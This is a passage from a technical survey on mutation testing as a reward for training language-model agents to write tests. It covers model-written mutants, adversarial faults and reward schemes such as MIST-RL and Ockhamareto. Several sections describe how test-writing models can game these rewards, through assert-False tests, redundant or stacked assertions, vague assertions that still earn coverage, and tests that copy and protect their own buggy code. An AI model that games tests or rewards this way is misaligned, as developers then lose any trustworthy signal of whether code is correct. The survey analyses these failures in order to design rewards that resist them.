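SMART splits a method into chunks along its control flow, such as a single loop or `if` statement, and requests mutants for one chunk at a time. It also searches 130,000 real bugs for similar code to use as examples, and fine-tunes the model on 13,760 mutants coupled with real bugs. On average across the models, the share of requested mutants that the model returned rose from 42.9% with LLMut to 65.6% with SMART, and the share of bugs matched rose from 57.9% to 92.6%.

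The share of mutants coupled with a real bug rose only from 53.1% to 54.9%, so most of SMART's gain probably came from generating more mutants and spreading them over more of the code. With SMART, a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters matched 93.6% of the bugs in the first set, compared with 89.4% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. This result may be more useful for training. However, SMART sends an average of 4.6 prompts per method, while LLMut sends one, and SMART uses about six times as many tokens.

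### Equivalence and reproducibility

In two studies, language models produced equivalent mutants more often than rule-based tools did, but the size of the difference depends on which mutants are counted. Among all usable mutants, Wang, Chen and colleagues estimated that 3.1% of GPT-4o's were equivalent, compared with 2.0% of those from the rule-based tool Major. Tip and colleagues sampled only mutants that had survived the tests, and found that 105 of 517 from LLMorpheus were equivalent, compared with 5 of 430 from the rule-based StrykerJS. Equivalent mutants make up a larger share of survivors because tests remove many of the others. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites estimates of 4% to 39% for real software.

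The rate among survivors matters most when an agent has to write tests for a list of surviving mutants. At LLMorpheus's rate, a fifth of the mutants on the list would be impossible to kill. Some of these would be easy to filter out, such as those that pass an extra argument to a JavaScript function that ignores it.

A rule-based tool makes the same mutants every time, but a language model may not, even at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token. With CodeLlama 34B at that setting, between 89% and 99% of LLMorpheus's mutants for each program appeared in all five runs. The results varied much more with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3. For GRPO, the training code should therefore make the mutants once per group and use them for every suite, just as it uses the same fuzzed inputs for every program.

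### Faults written to pass the existing tests

LLMorpheus and LLMut's standard prompt don't show the model the tests, so the tests already catch many of their mutants. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) made the task adversarial. They gave the model the problem statement, the reference program and the existing tests. The model has to look for a gap in the tests, plan a small change that exploits it, and work through each test by hand to check that the faulty program still passes.

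For `split_batches`, the prompt would include the three tests from the kill matrix. In both tests with a valid batch size, the number of items is a multiple of that size. A model could use this pattern to write the mutant shown at the start of this section.

Kiele and colleagues requested one mutant for each of 164 HumanEval problems and 378 MBPP problems. They first ran each mutant on the benchmark's original tests, which number only a few per problem, and then ran those that passed on the much larger test sets from EvalPlus. A mutant that passes the original tests but fails an EvalPlus test is a confirmed fault. The table gives the results for mutants from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models, and from mutmut.

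| Benchmark and source | Invalid | Caught by the original tests | Confirmed fault | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, mutmut | 37.4% | 51.8% | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| HumanEval, Gemini without the tests | 0.0% | 87.2% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
| HumanEval, Gemini with the tests | 4.3% | 2.4% | 87.8% | 5.5% |
| MBPP, mutmut | 44.2% | 44.3% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| MBPP, Gemini without the tests | 2.6% | 69.0% | 23.0% | 5.3% |
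| MBPP, Gemini with the tests | 5.6% | 0.5% | 79.1% | 14.8% |

Seeing the tests helped every model, and the difference was very large. The weakest, GPT-4.1 Mini, went from 5.5% to 31.7% on HumanEval. Wang, Chen and colleagues had also tried adding tests to LLMut's prompt, but their results got slightly worse. Kiele and colleagues suspect this was because the prompt included the tests only as background and didn't tell the model to write mutants that would pass them.

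The gap between Gemini and mutmut looks smaller in absolute numbers. For the HumanEval problems, mutmut made 2,841 mutants, about 17 per problem, and 126 were confirmed faults. Gemini made 164 mutants, and 144 were confirmed faults. Gemini's main advantage on HumanEval was therefore that a much larger share of its mutants were confirmed faults. On MBPP, it also found many more faults than mutmut, 299 compared with 195.

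Gemini's faults weren't clearly more subtle either, as measured by the share of EvalPlus tests that a confirmed fault fails (a lower share means a subtler fault). The median share was roughly 10% to 30% whether or not Gemini had access to the tests, and mutmut's faults were similar. The prompt leads Gemini to write faults that get past the tests it was shown, but those faults may not be hard for other tests to find.

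Feedback can largely replace access to the tests. When Gemini had up to three attempts and was told which input had exposed its mutant, its success rate without the tests rose from 12.2% to 83.5%. With both the tests and the feedback, it reached 98.2%. Gemini needed an average of 2.3 attempts per problem without the tests, about twice as many as with them.

GPT-5.1 Codex Mini wasted fewer mutants than mutmut, so it took less time per confirmed fault. On HumanEval, the model took about 30 seconds per problem to write one mutant, while mutmut took 2.4 seconds per mutant. But for each confirmed fault, the model took 36.6 seconds and mutmut took 54.0. On MBPP, the times per confirmed fault were 22.5 and about 42 seconds. These running times leave out the price of the model's tokens, so mutmut may still be cheaper. For four of the five models, access to the tests also reduced the number of tokens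 per confirmed fault.

### How far the larger test set can confirm a fault

A mutant that passes every EvalPlus test is either equivalent to the reference program or has a fault that the tests miss. One of the researchers reviewed all 65 such mutants from Gemini's best set-up and found that nine were equivalent and 49 had real faults. For instance, in a HumanEval problem about counting how often a substring occurs in a string, EvalPlus never tests an empty substring. The confirmed rates therefore understate how often Gemini wrote a real fault, although a single reviewer may have made mistakes.

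In the other seven cases, the problem statement didn't determine the right answer. One problem is to merge three dictionaries, but the statement doesn't specify which value to keep if a key appears twice. A model that has to get past every test has a reason to look for such gaps, which could harm training. For example, a mutant of `split_batches` that evens out its batches still meets the contract, so rewarding a test for killing it would teach the agent to reject correct programs.

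Most projects don't have a second, much larger test set. A training task can instead use a fuzzer to check each mutant against the contract, and keep only the mutants that break it on at least one fuzzed input. For `split_batches`, this would remove the mutant that evens out its batches and keep the one that drops partial batches.

### AdverTest

*Test vs Mutant* (Chang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes AdverTest, which alternates between two language-model agents. One writes tests, and the other writes one-line mutants in places that the tests don't reach or where earlier mutants have survived. The first agent then receives the surviving mutants and writes tests to kill them. Neither model's weights change, so the improvement comes entirely from this exchange.

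On 200 real Java bugs, AdverTest's tests caught 66.6%, compared with 61.4% for HITS, the best other method that uses a language model, and 44.4% for EvoSuite. One of the bugs made a layout function fail when a block was wider than its container. A mutant that replaced `Math.max` with `Math.min` survived the first tests, and the test that AdverTest wrote to kill it also caught the real bug. This was a little easier than finding an unknown bug, because AdverTest works from the fixed program. The fix included `Math.max`, so the mutant nearly undid it. A training task with a reference program has the same advantage, since the reference already has the guards that faulty programs lack.

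Chang and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time on 50 of the bugs:

| Version | Bugs caught |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54% |
| Mutants from Major instead of a model | 46% |
| Surviving mutants, but without their details | 40% |
| Uncovered lines instead of surviving mutants | 34% |
| First set of tests only | 26% |

With rule-based mutants from Major, the tests found four fewer bugs out of 50, which is too few to be sure of a difference. Most of the improvement over a single round of tests remained. Having specific mutants to kill seems to have mattered more than whether rules or a language model produced them.

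Where the mutants are placed also matters. When Chang and colleagues ported AdverTest to Python, many lines that the tests ran had no mutants, and the system caught 7 of 12 bugs. After they added mutants on those lines, it caught 11. Twelve bugs is a small sample, but the result fits SMART's gain from spreading mutants over more of the code.

### How the source of mutants affects training

The best evidence about training comes from Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to fix real bug reports and write a test for each fix. The reward depended partly on how many faulty versions of the fix the test rejected. Fixed rules generated some of the faulty versions, and Claude Opus 4.8, whose weights did not change during training, wrote the others.

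Four otherwise similar runs differed in the source of their mutants. The second column of the table shows how often the agent's test killed every mutant of a training task. The third shows the share of new mutants that its tests killed on tasks outside the training set, where the new mutants were created only after the test was final. Precision is the share of fixes accepted by the agent's test that were correct.

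| Source of mutants in training | Training tasks with no survivors | New mutants killed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 100% | 66% | 35.0% |
| Weak model of the same size | 99% | 71% | 37.5% |
| Model from the same family | 95% | 78% | 39.8% |
| Strong model | 88% | 85% | 41.7% |

With rules only, the tests looked perfect in training but missed a third of the new mutants. With the strong model, they looked worse in training but caught many more of the new mutants. Overfitting to the kinds of fault used in training would produce this pattern. The last two columns come from tasks that were new to the agent, so part of each gap may be due to unfamiliar code. But the tasks were new in all four runs, so this can't easily explain why the gap shrinks from 34 points to 3.

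The precision figures are the more convincing evidence because they depend on whether fixes were correct, not on what produced the mutants. They also show that rule-based mutants are useful. Precision was 29.5% in a run without mutants, and rule-based mutants alone provided almost half of the full system's improvement over that baseline.

A small calculation shows why killing every mutant proves so little. Suppose a test misses a share ρ of the mutants that a generator can produce. It kills M independently drawn mutants with probability (1 − ρ)^M. If all M die, we can say with 95% confidence that

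ρ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/M).

Mohsin and colleagues used eight mutants per candidate fix in training. For M = 8, the limit is about 31%, so a test could kill all eight and still miss nearly a third of the same generator's mutants. For M = 32, the limit is 8.9%. Both figures assume that the test was final before anyone drew the mutants, but in training the agent saw surviving mutants and could revise its test to kill them. The formula also does not apply to faults from other sources.

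For `split_batches`, the three tests in the kill matrix kill all four non-equivalent rule-based mutants. A suite that adds a test with five items and a size of 2 gets the same score, so GRPO doesn't favor it. When the model-written mutant from the start of this section is added to the four, the smaller suite scores 0.80 and the larger one scores 1.00.

### Faults from other sources

Mohsin and colleagues also ran the finished tests on four sets of wrong programs, each less like the training mutants than the one before. The table shows the share of each set that the tests rejected. The middle column is for the model after training on good examples but before training with a reward for killing mutants.

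| Wrong programs | Original model | After examples | After mutation rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants from familiar rules | 72% | 80% | 91% |
| Mutants from rules not used in training | 64% | 73% | 84% |
| Mutants from a model not used in training | 58% | 68% | 79% |
| Wrong fixes that other systems wrote in earnest | 51% | 62% | 74% |

The rate probably fell from 91% to 74% because the sets further down the table were harder, not because the model had overfitted. Mohsin and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing distance from the training mutants, but the original model had never trained on these mutants, and its rate fell even more, from 72% to 51%. The last stage of training added 11 or 12 points in every row, so what the model learned from mutants carried over almost completely to real mistakes. The tests still accepted between 76% and 80% of correct alternative fixes, so they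 weren't simply rejecting everything.

These rates come from the run with the strong model's mutants. A similar table for the rules-only run would show whether its tests also carry over, but the 66% for new mutants suggests they would do worse.

### Choosing between them

Rule-based mutants are a sensible place to start. They are reproducible and take little compute to generate, and an agent can learn a lot from them while its tests still have weak assertions or skip whole branches. They stop being useful as a reward when every test suite in a group kills all of them. By then, most of the remaining gaps in the tests are probably ones that only less regular faults can expose.

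Model-written mutants are the better choice from then on, if the model is strong. StarChat's poor results and the smaller training benefit from the weak model suggest that a small, untuned model loses much of the advantage, although SMART shows that fine-tuning can make up for size. Model-written mutants also need more filtering to remove code that doesn't run, duplicates and changes that the contract allows.

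Faults written to pass the existing tests are most useful for finding what a fairly good suite still misses. In GRPO, if the model writes separate mutants against each suite, a strong suite faces harder mutants than a weak one and may unfairly get a lower score. The training code can avoid this by running every suite in the group on all the mutants written against any of them.

For training, the evidence favors a mix of the two kinds of mutants. The best run in Mohsin and colleagues' comparison combined rules with a strong model, though none of the four runs used model-written mutants alone. It makes sense to score the two kinds separately and average the scores, since a tool like mutmut can make 17 mutants for every one that a model writes. Developers should also keep one source of mutants out of training, for the same reason that they need a held-out fuzzer. A collection of real mistakes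 is the best choice for this, followed by mutants from a different model, and then by a few extra rules.

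## Rewarding test suites for the mutants they catch

If a training task has a trusted reference program and a set of mutants, the simplest reward for a test suite is

reward = mutation score if every test passes on the reference program, otherwise 0.

Without that condition, a test that contains only `assert False` would earn full marks.

Even the best current agents write test suites that miss many mutants. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications and had them write a complete test suite for each. On average, 96.1% of Claude Opus 5's tests passed on the reference program, but its suites killed only 55.5% of the mutants. GPT-6 Astra's figures were 94.3% and 50.1%. Mutation scores did not change when the agents could run the reference program, which suggests that their main weakness is choosing what to test. For example,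 one application had to accept several file paths, but a test from GPT-5.6 Sol checked only one of them, so a mutant that ignored the second path survived.

### Problems with the plain reward

Five mutants of `split_batches` are enough to show two of the problems. Four are the rule-based mutants that a test can kill, and the fifth is the model-written one that drops partial batches.

| Test | Mutants it kills |
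|---|---|
| Four items, size 2 | `range` starts at 1, `i-size` |
| Three items, size 1 | `size <= 1`, `range` starts at 1, `i-size` |
| Three items, size −1 | Guard deleted |
| Five items, size 2 | `range` starts at 1, `i-size`, partial batches dropped |

The last three tests kill all five mutants, so the reward is 1.00. Adding the four-item test, or a hundred copies of it, leaves the reward at 1.00, so the reward doesn't discourage redundant tests. GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, so a good score reinforces the redundant test as much as the useful ones.

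Early in training, the reward may also be 0 for nearly every suite. In *Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-9B wrote five tests per programming problem from the description alone. Before training, it got all five right on only 6.34% of the problems. If sampled suites were fully correct at that rate, at least 59% of groups of eight would have no fully correct suite and so no training signal.

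A softer reward gives partial credit for correct tests. Huang and colleagues used

quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference + 0.8 × mutation score.

Qwen3.5-4B, trained with GRPO on this reward alone, served as a baseline. Its mutation score rose only from 14.5% to 18.9% on ULT, a benchmark of Python library functions, and changed by between −3.0 and +0.1 points on four other benchmarks. The trained model also wrote far too many tests, typically more than ten per function.

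### Paying only for new kills

MIST-RL, from Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, goes through a suite one test at a time and keeps a history of the mutants killed so far. Let M(Tₜ) be the set of mutants that test t kills. The history starts empty, and after each test it becomes

Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ M(Tₜ).

The test earns credit only for mutants that are not yet in the history. If mutant m has weight wₘ, that credit is

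Δₜ = sum of wₘ over the mutants in M(Tₜ) but not in Hₜ₋₁.

A test that kills nothing new gets a penalty that grows with its position in the suite:

ρₜ = 0.5 × e^(t/10).

The reward for test t then depends on which of three things happens:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The test fails on the reference program | Fixed penalty |
| It passes but kills no new mutant | −ρₜ |
| It passes and kills at least one new mutant | 0.05 × assertion quality + β × Δₜ |

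The quality term favors specific assertions, such as exact equality. The suite's total reward is the sum of its tests' rewards divided by √K, where K is the number of tests. A suite that doesn't parse or contains no tests gets −100. The paper's table gives β as 3 and the fixed penalty as −1, but elsewhere the appendix gives them as 1 and −10.

*TestDecision* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to judge each test by what it adds. It shows that always choosing the test with the largest gain reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, of the best possible result for the same number of tests. The proof counts covered lines or branches, but it also works for killed mutants. The guarantee assumes a search over every possible test, though, which a language model doesn't do. In the same paper, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters gained little coverage after their first two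 or three tests, and telling them which lines they had missed didn't help much. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B killed 33.81% of mutants with or without that information, which is a reason to train the model instead of only prompting it.

The four tests of `split_batches` show how MIST-RL's reward works. With β = 3, a weight of 1 for each mutant and no quality term, the rewards are:

| Test, in order | New kills | Reward |
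|---|---|---|
| Three items, size 1 | 3 | +9.00 |
| Three items, size −1 | 1 | +3.00 |
| Four items, size 2 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Five items, size 2 | 1 | +3.00 |

The total is 14.33, and dividing by √4 gives 7.16. Without the redundant test, the suite would get 15/√3, or 8.66, so the penalty and the division both favor leaving it out. But the first test alone would get 9.00, more than the suite that kills every mutant. A second test has to add at least 41% to the total to raise the reward, which is hard for a test that catches one rare fault. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the division, so the division may not have affected training.

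The penalty also depends on the order of the tests. If the four-item test comes first, it kills two new mutants, and each of the other three still kills at least one. No test then gets a penalty, although the suite is the same.

The new kills add up to the number of mutants the whole suite kills, whatever order the tests are in. MIST-RL combines the rewards into one number, so GRPO still gives every test in the suite the same advantage. Most of the difference between this combined reward and a plain mutation score must therefore come from the penalties and the division.

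### What MIST-RL achieved

Zhu and colleagues started from CodeRM-8B, a model that other researchers had already fine-tuned to write tests.

| Benchmark | CodeRM-8B: mutants killed | CodeRM-8B: tests | MIST-RL: mutants killed | MIST-RL: tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 45.53% | 7.61 | 74.03% | 6.14 |
| MBPP+ | 61.08% | 6.55 | 70.27% | 5.17 |
| DS-1000 | 49.08% | 7.37 | 57.90% | 5.78 |

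Removing the redundancy penalty left the HumanEval+ mutation score high but increased the average suite from 6.14 to 14.20 tests. Ignoring the history of earlier kills lowered the mutation score to 65.1%. That version rewards every repeated kill of the same mutant, which makes it a worse reward than a plain mutation score, so the drop is probably larger than the benefit of counting only new kills.

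One example involves a function that checks whether rotating a list can sort it. The function tries every rotation, starting with a shift of one position, and a mutant starts with a shift of two. CodeRM-8B tested `[3, 4, 5, 1, 2]`, which the mutant handles correctly. MIST-RL tested `[2, 1]`, which only a shift of one can sort, so the mutant wrongly returns false. (The code printed in the paper ends with `return True` where `return False` is meant. As printed, the function would accept every list and the test would kill nothing.)

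MIST-RL's advantage was much smaller when the test suites were used to choose correct programs. Llama 3 8B wrote ten programs for each HumanEval+ problem, and the one that passed the most test suites was selected. The selected program was correct for 48.78% of problems with MIST-RL's suites and 45.73% with CodeRM-8B's, a difference of five problems out of 164. With 20 programs per problem, the difference was only two problems (62.80% against 61.59%). MIST-RL had trained on mutants made by six families of edit rules, while these programs contained a model's own mistakes, so some of MIST-RL's gain in mutation score may come from overfitting to those rules.

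### The Pareto gate

Huang and colleagues designed Ockhamareto to control the size of a suite without setting a price per test. It starts with the quality score above and compares the suites in each GRPO group. One suite dominates another if its quality is at least as high, it has no more tests, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. Suites that no other suite dominates form the Pareto front, and only they get a bonus:

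bonus = 0.15 + 0.15 × rank,

where the rank runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for suites with fewer tests.

Here are four possible suites for `split_batches`, if the smallest suite on the front has rank 1 and the largest has rank 0. Ockhamareto subtracts the group's mean to get the advantage but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Suite | Tests | Mutants killed | Quality | Bonus | Advantage without bonus | Advantage with bonus |
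|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but the four-item test | 3 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.15 | +0.20 | +0.24 |
| All four tests | 4 | 5 | 1.00 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.09 |
| Only the test with size 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Only the four-item test | 1 | 2 | 0.52 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.39 |

Unlike the quality score, the bonus distinguishes the first two suites. It also makes the third suite's advantage positive, even though that suite misses two of the five mutants. Huang and colleagues write that a suite that gives up quality to be smaller earns nothing, but their formula gives such a suite the bonus unless another suite of the same size or smaller is at least as good.

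### Credit for each test

Ockhamareto also adjusts the advantage within a suite. It scores each test by the fraction of all mutants that the test was the first to kill. A test that fails on the reference gets a penalty instead. The training code subtracts the suite's average score from each test's score, multiplies the result by 0.5, and adds it to the advantage of every token in that test.

In the paper's example, three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants. Their scores are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, which average 0.14, so the adjustments are +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. The second test killed two mutants that the first had not, yet it loses almost as much as the third, which killed no new ones.

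Counting only first kills makes a test's credit depend on its position in the suite, as in MIST-RL. If the four-item test comes first in the suite of four, it gets credit for two mutants and each of the others gets credit for one. It is then the only test with a positive adjustment, even though it is redundant. Huang and colleagues favor early tests deliberately, because developers often run only the first few. Where test order doesn't matter, the training code could instead count the mutants that no other test in the suite kills. The four-item test would then get 0 and each of the others would get 1.

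To find a test's tokens, the training code converts the suite to text and back to tokens, then checks that the new tokens match the originals. They matched in 67.8% of rollouts, and the other rollouts received the ordinary advantage.

### What Ockhamareto achieved

The table shows mutation scores for Qwen3.5-4B using at most the first five tests of each suite. For CodeContests, the scores use real wrong submissions from programming contests instead of mutants.

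| Benchmark | Untrained | Quality score only | MIST-RL, reimplemented | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULT | 14.5% | 18.9% | 31.3% | 49.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 69.1% | 69.2% | 74.5% | 81.6% |
| MBPP+ | 58.5% | 57.9% | 64.0% | 67.8% |
| CodeContests | 11.6% | 10.0% | 32.4% | 44.6% |
| TestGenEval-Lite | 16.6% | 13.6% | 18.4% | 23.1% |

On ULT, Ockhamareto used an average of 2.60 tests and the reimplemented MIST-RL used 4.67. The CodeContests result is the most encouraging for training on mutants, because the tests also caught mistakes people really made. The gains were largest on ULT and CodeContests, where most of the untrained model's tests failed on the reference program, and part of the improvement there came from more of the tests being correct.

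The comparison with MIST-RL needs some caution. Huang and colleagues describe their version of MIST-RL as writing one test per rollout, while the original pseudocode scores a finished suite. In their experiments on per-test credit, which include the main ULT result, they also selected the training step with the highest mutation score, which probably inflates the 49.9% somewhat. The limit of five tests discarded about 60% of what the other trained models wrote, but this doesn't explain the whole lead. When Huang and colleagues sampled 50 suites per function and allowed larger ones, MIST-RL's best suites still trailed the best from any method by about 20 points.

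The gains from the two components overlap a good deal. Per-test credit without the Pareto bonus reached 40.0%, and the bonus without per-test credit reached 41.2%. Either one provides about 70% of their combined improvement over the quality score alone.

As the Ockhamareto model size increased from 4 billion to 9 billion and then 27 billion parameters, the mutation score on ULT rose from 49.9% to 54.3% and then 61.0%. But the share of tests that passed on the reference fell from 68.8% to 64.2% and then 60.1%. During training, running the tests on the reference shows which ones are wrong. An agent writing tests for a new tool has no reference, so two in five of its tests might reject a correct program. For that use, a weight of only 0.2 for correctness in the quality score seems too low.

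### How many tests are enough

Huang and colleagues also looked at 100 functions to find the number of tests after which adding more helps little. The median was 3, but the number ranged from 1 to 14 and was not significantly related to a function's length or complexity. A fixed limit on the number of tests would therefore be wrong for many functions.

Whole applications need far larger suites. The median reference suite in *TestSuiteBench* has 679 tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol's suites were about 80% smaller. Egashira and colleagues found that suites with more tests generally killed more mutants, so a strong preference for short suites could do harm here. MIST-RL's penalty is unusable at this scale without new settings, because it would subtract about 11,000 from the reward for a redundant test in position 100, while a newly killed mutant adds 3.

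### Starting with easy faults

Neither method does much about the shortage of early successes on large tasks. *TestSmith* addresses it with a curriculum in three stages:

1. single functions with simple operator changes
2. single functions with model-written bugs, such as boundary mistakes and incomplete handling of cases
3. tasks that span several files of a repository.

The reward depends on the faults a test exposes, with a penalty if the test fails on correct code. Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO this way raised its success rate within five attempts from 56.50% to 74.19% on 500 held-out problems. The mutation score rose from 74.99% to 100%, and line and branch coverage reached 99.22%. These figures compare the trained model with the untrained one, so they don't show how much the curriculum contributed. A test suite can also have weaknesses despite a mutation score of 100%, as in Mohsin and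 colleagues' run with rule-based mutants.

### Vague and stacked assertions

Ockhamareto gives coverage no weight, because a test with a vague assertion can earn it in full. Rewards that include coverage need other safeguards. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CVeDRL*, found that a reward proportional to coverage led their model to test ordinary cases and overlook boundary conditions. They replaced the coverage c with

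(e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1),

which pays more for the last few branches. With α = 3, going from 90% to 100% coverage adds 0.27 instead of 0.10. This encourages tests to reach unusual branches, but not to check what happens there.

Hugging Face's *RL4TG Qwen3 8B Direct GRPO*, a model that writes Java tests, was trained with a reward that adds coverage to mutation score. Coverage counts only if the test calls the target method, contains an assertion and uses suitable data from the test itself. This excludes tests that check nothing, but a test with a vague assertion can still meet all three conditions. Because full coverage is worth as much as a perfect mutation score, such a test could earn a fairly high reward.

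A model can also raise its score by adding more assertions to each test. MIST-RL limits this by capping its quality term. Ockhamareto counts test functions, so a model could put every check into one function and get the bonus for a small suite. The reported suite sizes don't show how much this happened. The scoring partly discourages it, because a single wrong assertion makes the whole function fail on the reference, and the other checks in it then earn nothing.

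Some mutants reward assertions that are too specific. One of MIST-RL's edit rules replaces a string with an empty one or with "MUTATED". If the rule changes the error message in `split_batches`, only a test that checks the exact wording can kill the mutant. Training code should remove such mutants and any others that the contract allows.

### Copying the reference program's output

MIST-RL and Ockhamareto both include the reference program in the prompt, so the model can choose an input, work out what the code returns, and write that value into an assertion. The assertion is right if the reference is correct. But if the model later reads the faulty `split_batches`, the same method produces a test that expects two batches from five items. MIST-RL's experiment on choosing among candidate programs seems to have had this problem, because its prompt shows the model the program to be tested and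 most of the candidates were wrong.

The reference can instead stay hidden and serve only to score the tests, as in Liang and colleagues' experiment. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 steps with each of three rewards and scored its tests against 5 to 19 real wrong solutions per problem. All three rewards gave credit for correct tests. The second also gave credit for wrong programs that correct tests caught. The third added credit for wrong programs that a test's input would have caught if its expected output had been right. The table shows averages over three runs per reward.

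| Reward | Correct tests | Wrong programs the inputs could catch | Wrong programs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.59% | 24.06% | 12.23% |
| Correctness only | 47.04% | 21.60% | 14.36% |
| Plus programs caught | 45.59% | 23.59% | 14.19% |
| Plus both kinds of credit | 40.66% | 24.43% | 13.67% |

Rewarding kills did not increase the share of wrong programs caught. The differences in the last column are smaller than those between runs with the same reward. When rewarded only for correctness, the model chose easier inputs, which could catch fewer wrong programs than the inputs it chose before training. Rewarding kills led it to choose more revealing inputs, but it often got their expected outputs wrong. When it was rewarded for both, only 3 of the 27 inputs that could catch more than half of the wrong programs had the right expected output.

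Liang and colleagues gave the trained models the same inputs to check whether the kill reward had made the model worse at predicting outputs. The model trained with the kill reward was 1.18 points more accurate than the one trained on correctness alone. Its own tests were therefore less accurate because their inputs were harder.

Qwen3.5-9B is a small model and answered without extended reasoning. A service labelled GPT-5.6 Sol chose inputs that could catch 40.17% of the wrong programs, and its tests caught 38.61%. Its tests rarely missed a program because of a wrong expected output, so a reward for more revealing inputs would probably help such a model much more.

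## When the same agent writes the program and its tests

An agent that builds a tool usually writes the program and its tests together, so the obvious program to mutate is the agent's own. If that program is wrong, the mutation score can reward tests that assert its incorrect behavior.

Suppose the agent has written the version of `split_batches` that drops partial batches, and has copied its output for five items with a size of 2 into a test, which therefore expects two batches. A language model asked for variants of this program might make the division round up:

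```python
    return [items[k*size:(k+1)*size] for k in range(-(-len(items)//size))]
```

This variant correctly returns three batches, so the copied test fails on it, and the training code records a kill and gives the test credit. A test that expects three batches would expose the bug, but it fails on the agent's own program, so the training code discards it without credit before running any mutants.

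### How often tests share the program's mistake

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, counted tests that pass on the buggy version of a method and fail on the fixed version. They used the same 318 Java methods and 13 set-ups as in their study of mutation scores. Such tests made up 3.84% of those the models wrote after reading the buggy version, and 0.46% of those they wrote after reading the fixed version. Reading the buggy code also cut the share of tests that exposed the bug from 8.51% to 2.98%.

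These shares are small because most tests check behavior that the bug doesn't affect. It is more worrying that, when given buggy code, the average set-up wrote at least one test protecting the bug for 62 of the 318 methods, and at least one exposing it for only 45. Reasoning models wrote bug-protecting tests more often than the other models did (4.61% of their tests, compared with 2.94%).

Zhao and colleagues had each model describe what a method was meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. The number of methods with a bug-exposing test rose from 45 to 73, and the number with a bug-protecting test fell from 62 to 48. When the models had both the description and the code, they exposed bugs in only 52 methods. With neither, they exposed bugs in 55, more than the 45 with the buggy code alone. Descriptions don't fully solve the problem, because the model writes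 them from the buggy code and can copy the bug into them.

Errors also occur together when an agent writes a fix and a test for the same bug report. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, had an agent running GPT-5-mini do this for 433 real reports. A test was valid if it failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix. The agent got 166 fixes wrong. For 86 of these, its test was also invalid, and for the other 80, the test was valid but did not reject the wrong fix.

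If errors in fixes and tests were independent, both would be wrong for 10.6% of reports, but both were wrong for 19.9%. A shared misreading of the report would explain this, but so would differences in difficulty, since a confusing report makes both the fix and the test harder to write.

The 80 weak tests show that validity isn't enough. To measure the effect of weak tests, Tan and colleagues took tests from four existing tools and ran them on wrong fixes written by a model. They called a valid test lax if it accepted many of the fixes that a trusted test rejects, with the median as the cut-off. They then gave each test to an agent before it tried to fix the bug.

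| Test given to the agent | Bugs fixed without the test | Bugs fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and strict | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Valid but lax | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Invalid | 44.5% | 40.9% |

A lax test for `split_batches` might assert only that splitting five items with a batch size of 2 doesn't return `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]`. A program that returns all five items in one batch would pass it.

### Filtering the mutants with trusted tests

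Mohsin and colleagues, whose agent learns to write both a fix and its test, use trusted tests to decide which mutants are really wrong:

1. The agent reads a bug report, edits the code and writes a test with several assertions. It makes six attempts at each report.
2. Fixed rules and a strong model produce eight variants of the agent's patch, covering faults in boundaries, values, logic, control flow and side effects.
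3. The agent sees the variants that its test failed to catch, and can revise the patch or the test for up to three rounds.
4. Trusted tests, which the agent never sees, check the variants and the patches from the other five attempts. Only programs that fail become negatives, which are the programs that the agent's test should reject.
5. The agent's test runs on every negative. A kill counts only if an assertion fails, so an uncaught error earns nothing.

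In the `split_batches` example, the variant that rounds up passes the trusted tests, so the agent gets no credit for rejecting it. Patches from other attempts are useful negative examples because they contain mistakes the agent really makes. If another attempt also drops partial batches, the copied test accepts that program and the agent loses credit.

The rule about errors stops a test from earning credit just by running variants that crash, but it also discards some real detections. For example, the mutant with `size <= 1` wrongly raises `ValueError` when the size is 1. An ordinary test with that size finds the fault but earns nothing, because it ends in an uncaught error. To earn credit, the test would have to catch the error and then fail an assertion.

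The filter is also only as accurate as the trusted tests, which can be stricter than the contract. For a small tool, a fuzzer that checks the variants against the contract could replace those tests.

### A reward that puts the program first

Mohsin and colleagues score each finished attempt with

reward = 3.0 × C + 1.0 × V + 0.4 × E + 0.2 × P.

C is 1 if the patch passes the trusted tests and 0 otherwise. V scores the agent's test. E rewards edits in plausible places, and P rewards reproducing the bug before editing. Both E and P run from 0 to 1, and they count only if C is 1 or V is above 0. The score for the test is

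V = negatives killed / all negatives + 0.5 if the test kills every negative + honesty.

The honesty term is −0.5 if the test accepts the agent's own incorrect patch, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 if its result agrees with the trusted tests.

V can range from −0.5 to 1.5, so the last three terms of the reward add up to between −0.5 and 2.1. A correct patch adds 3.0, so an attempt with one gets at least 2.5, while an attempt with a wrong patch gets at most 2.1, however good its tests are.

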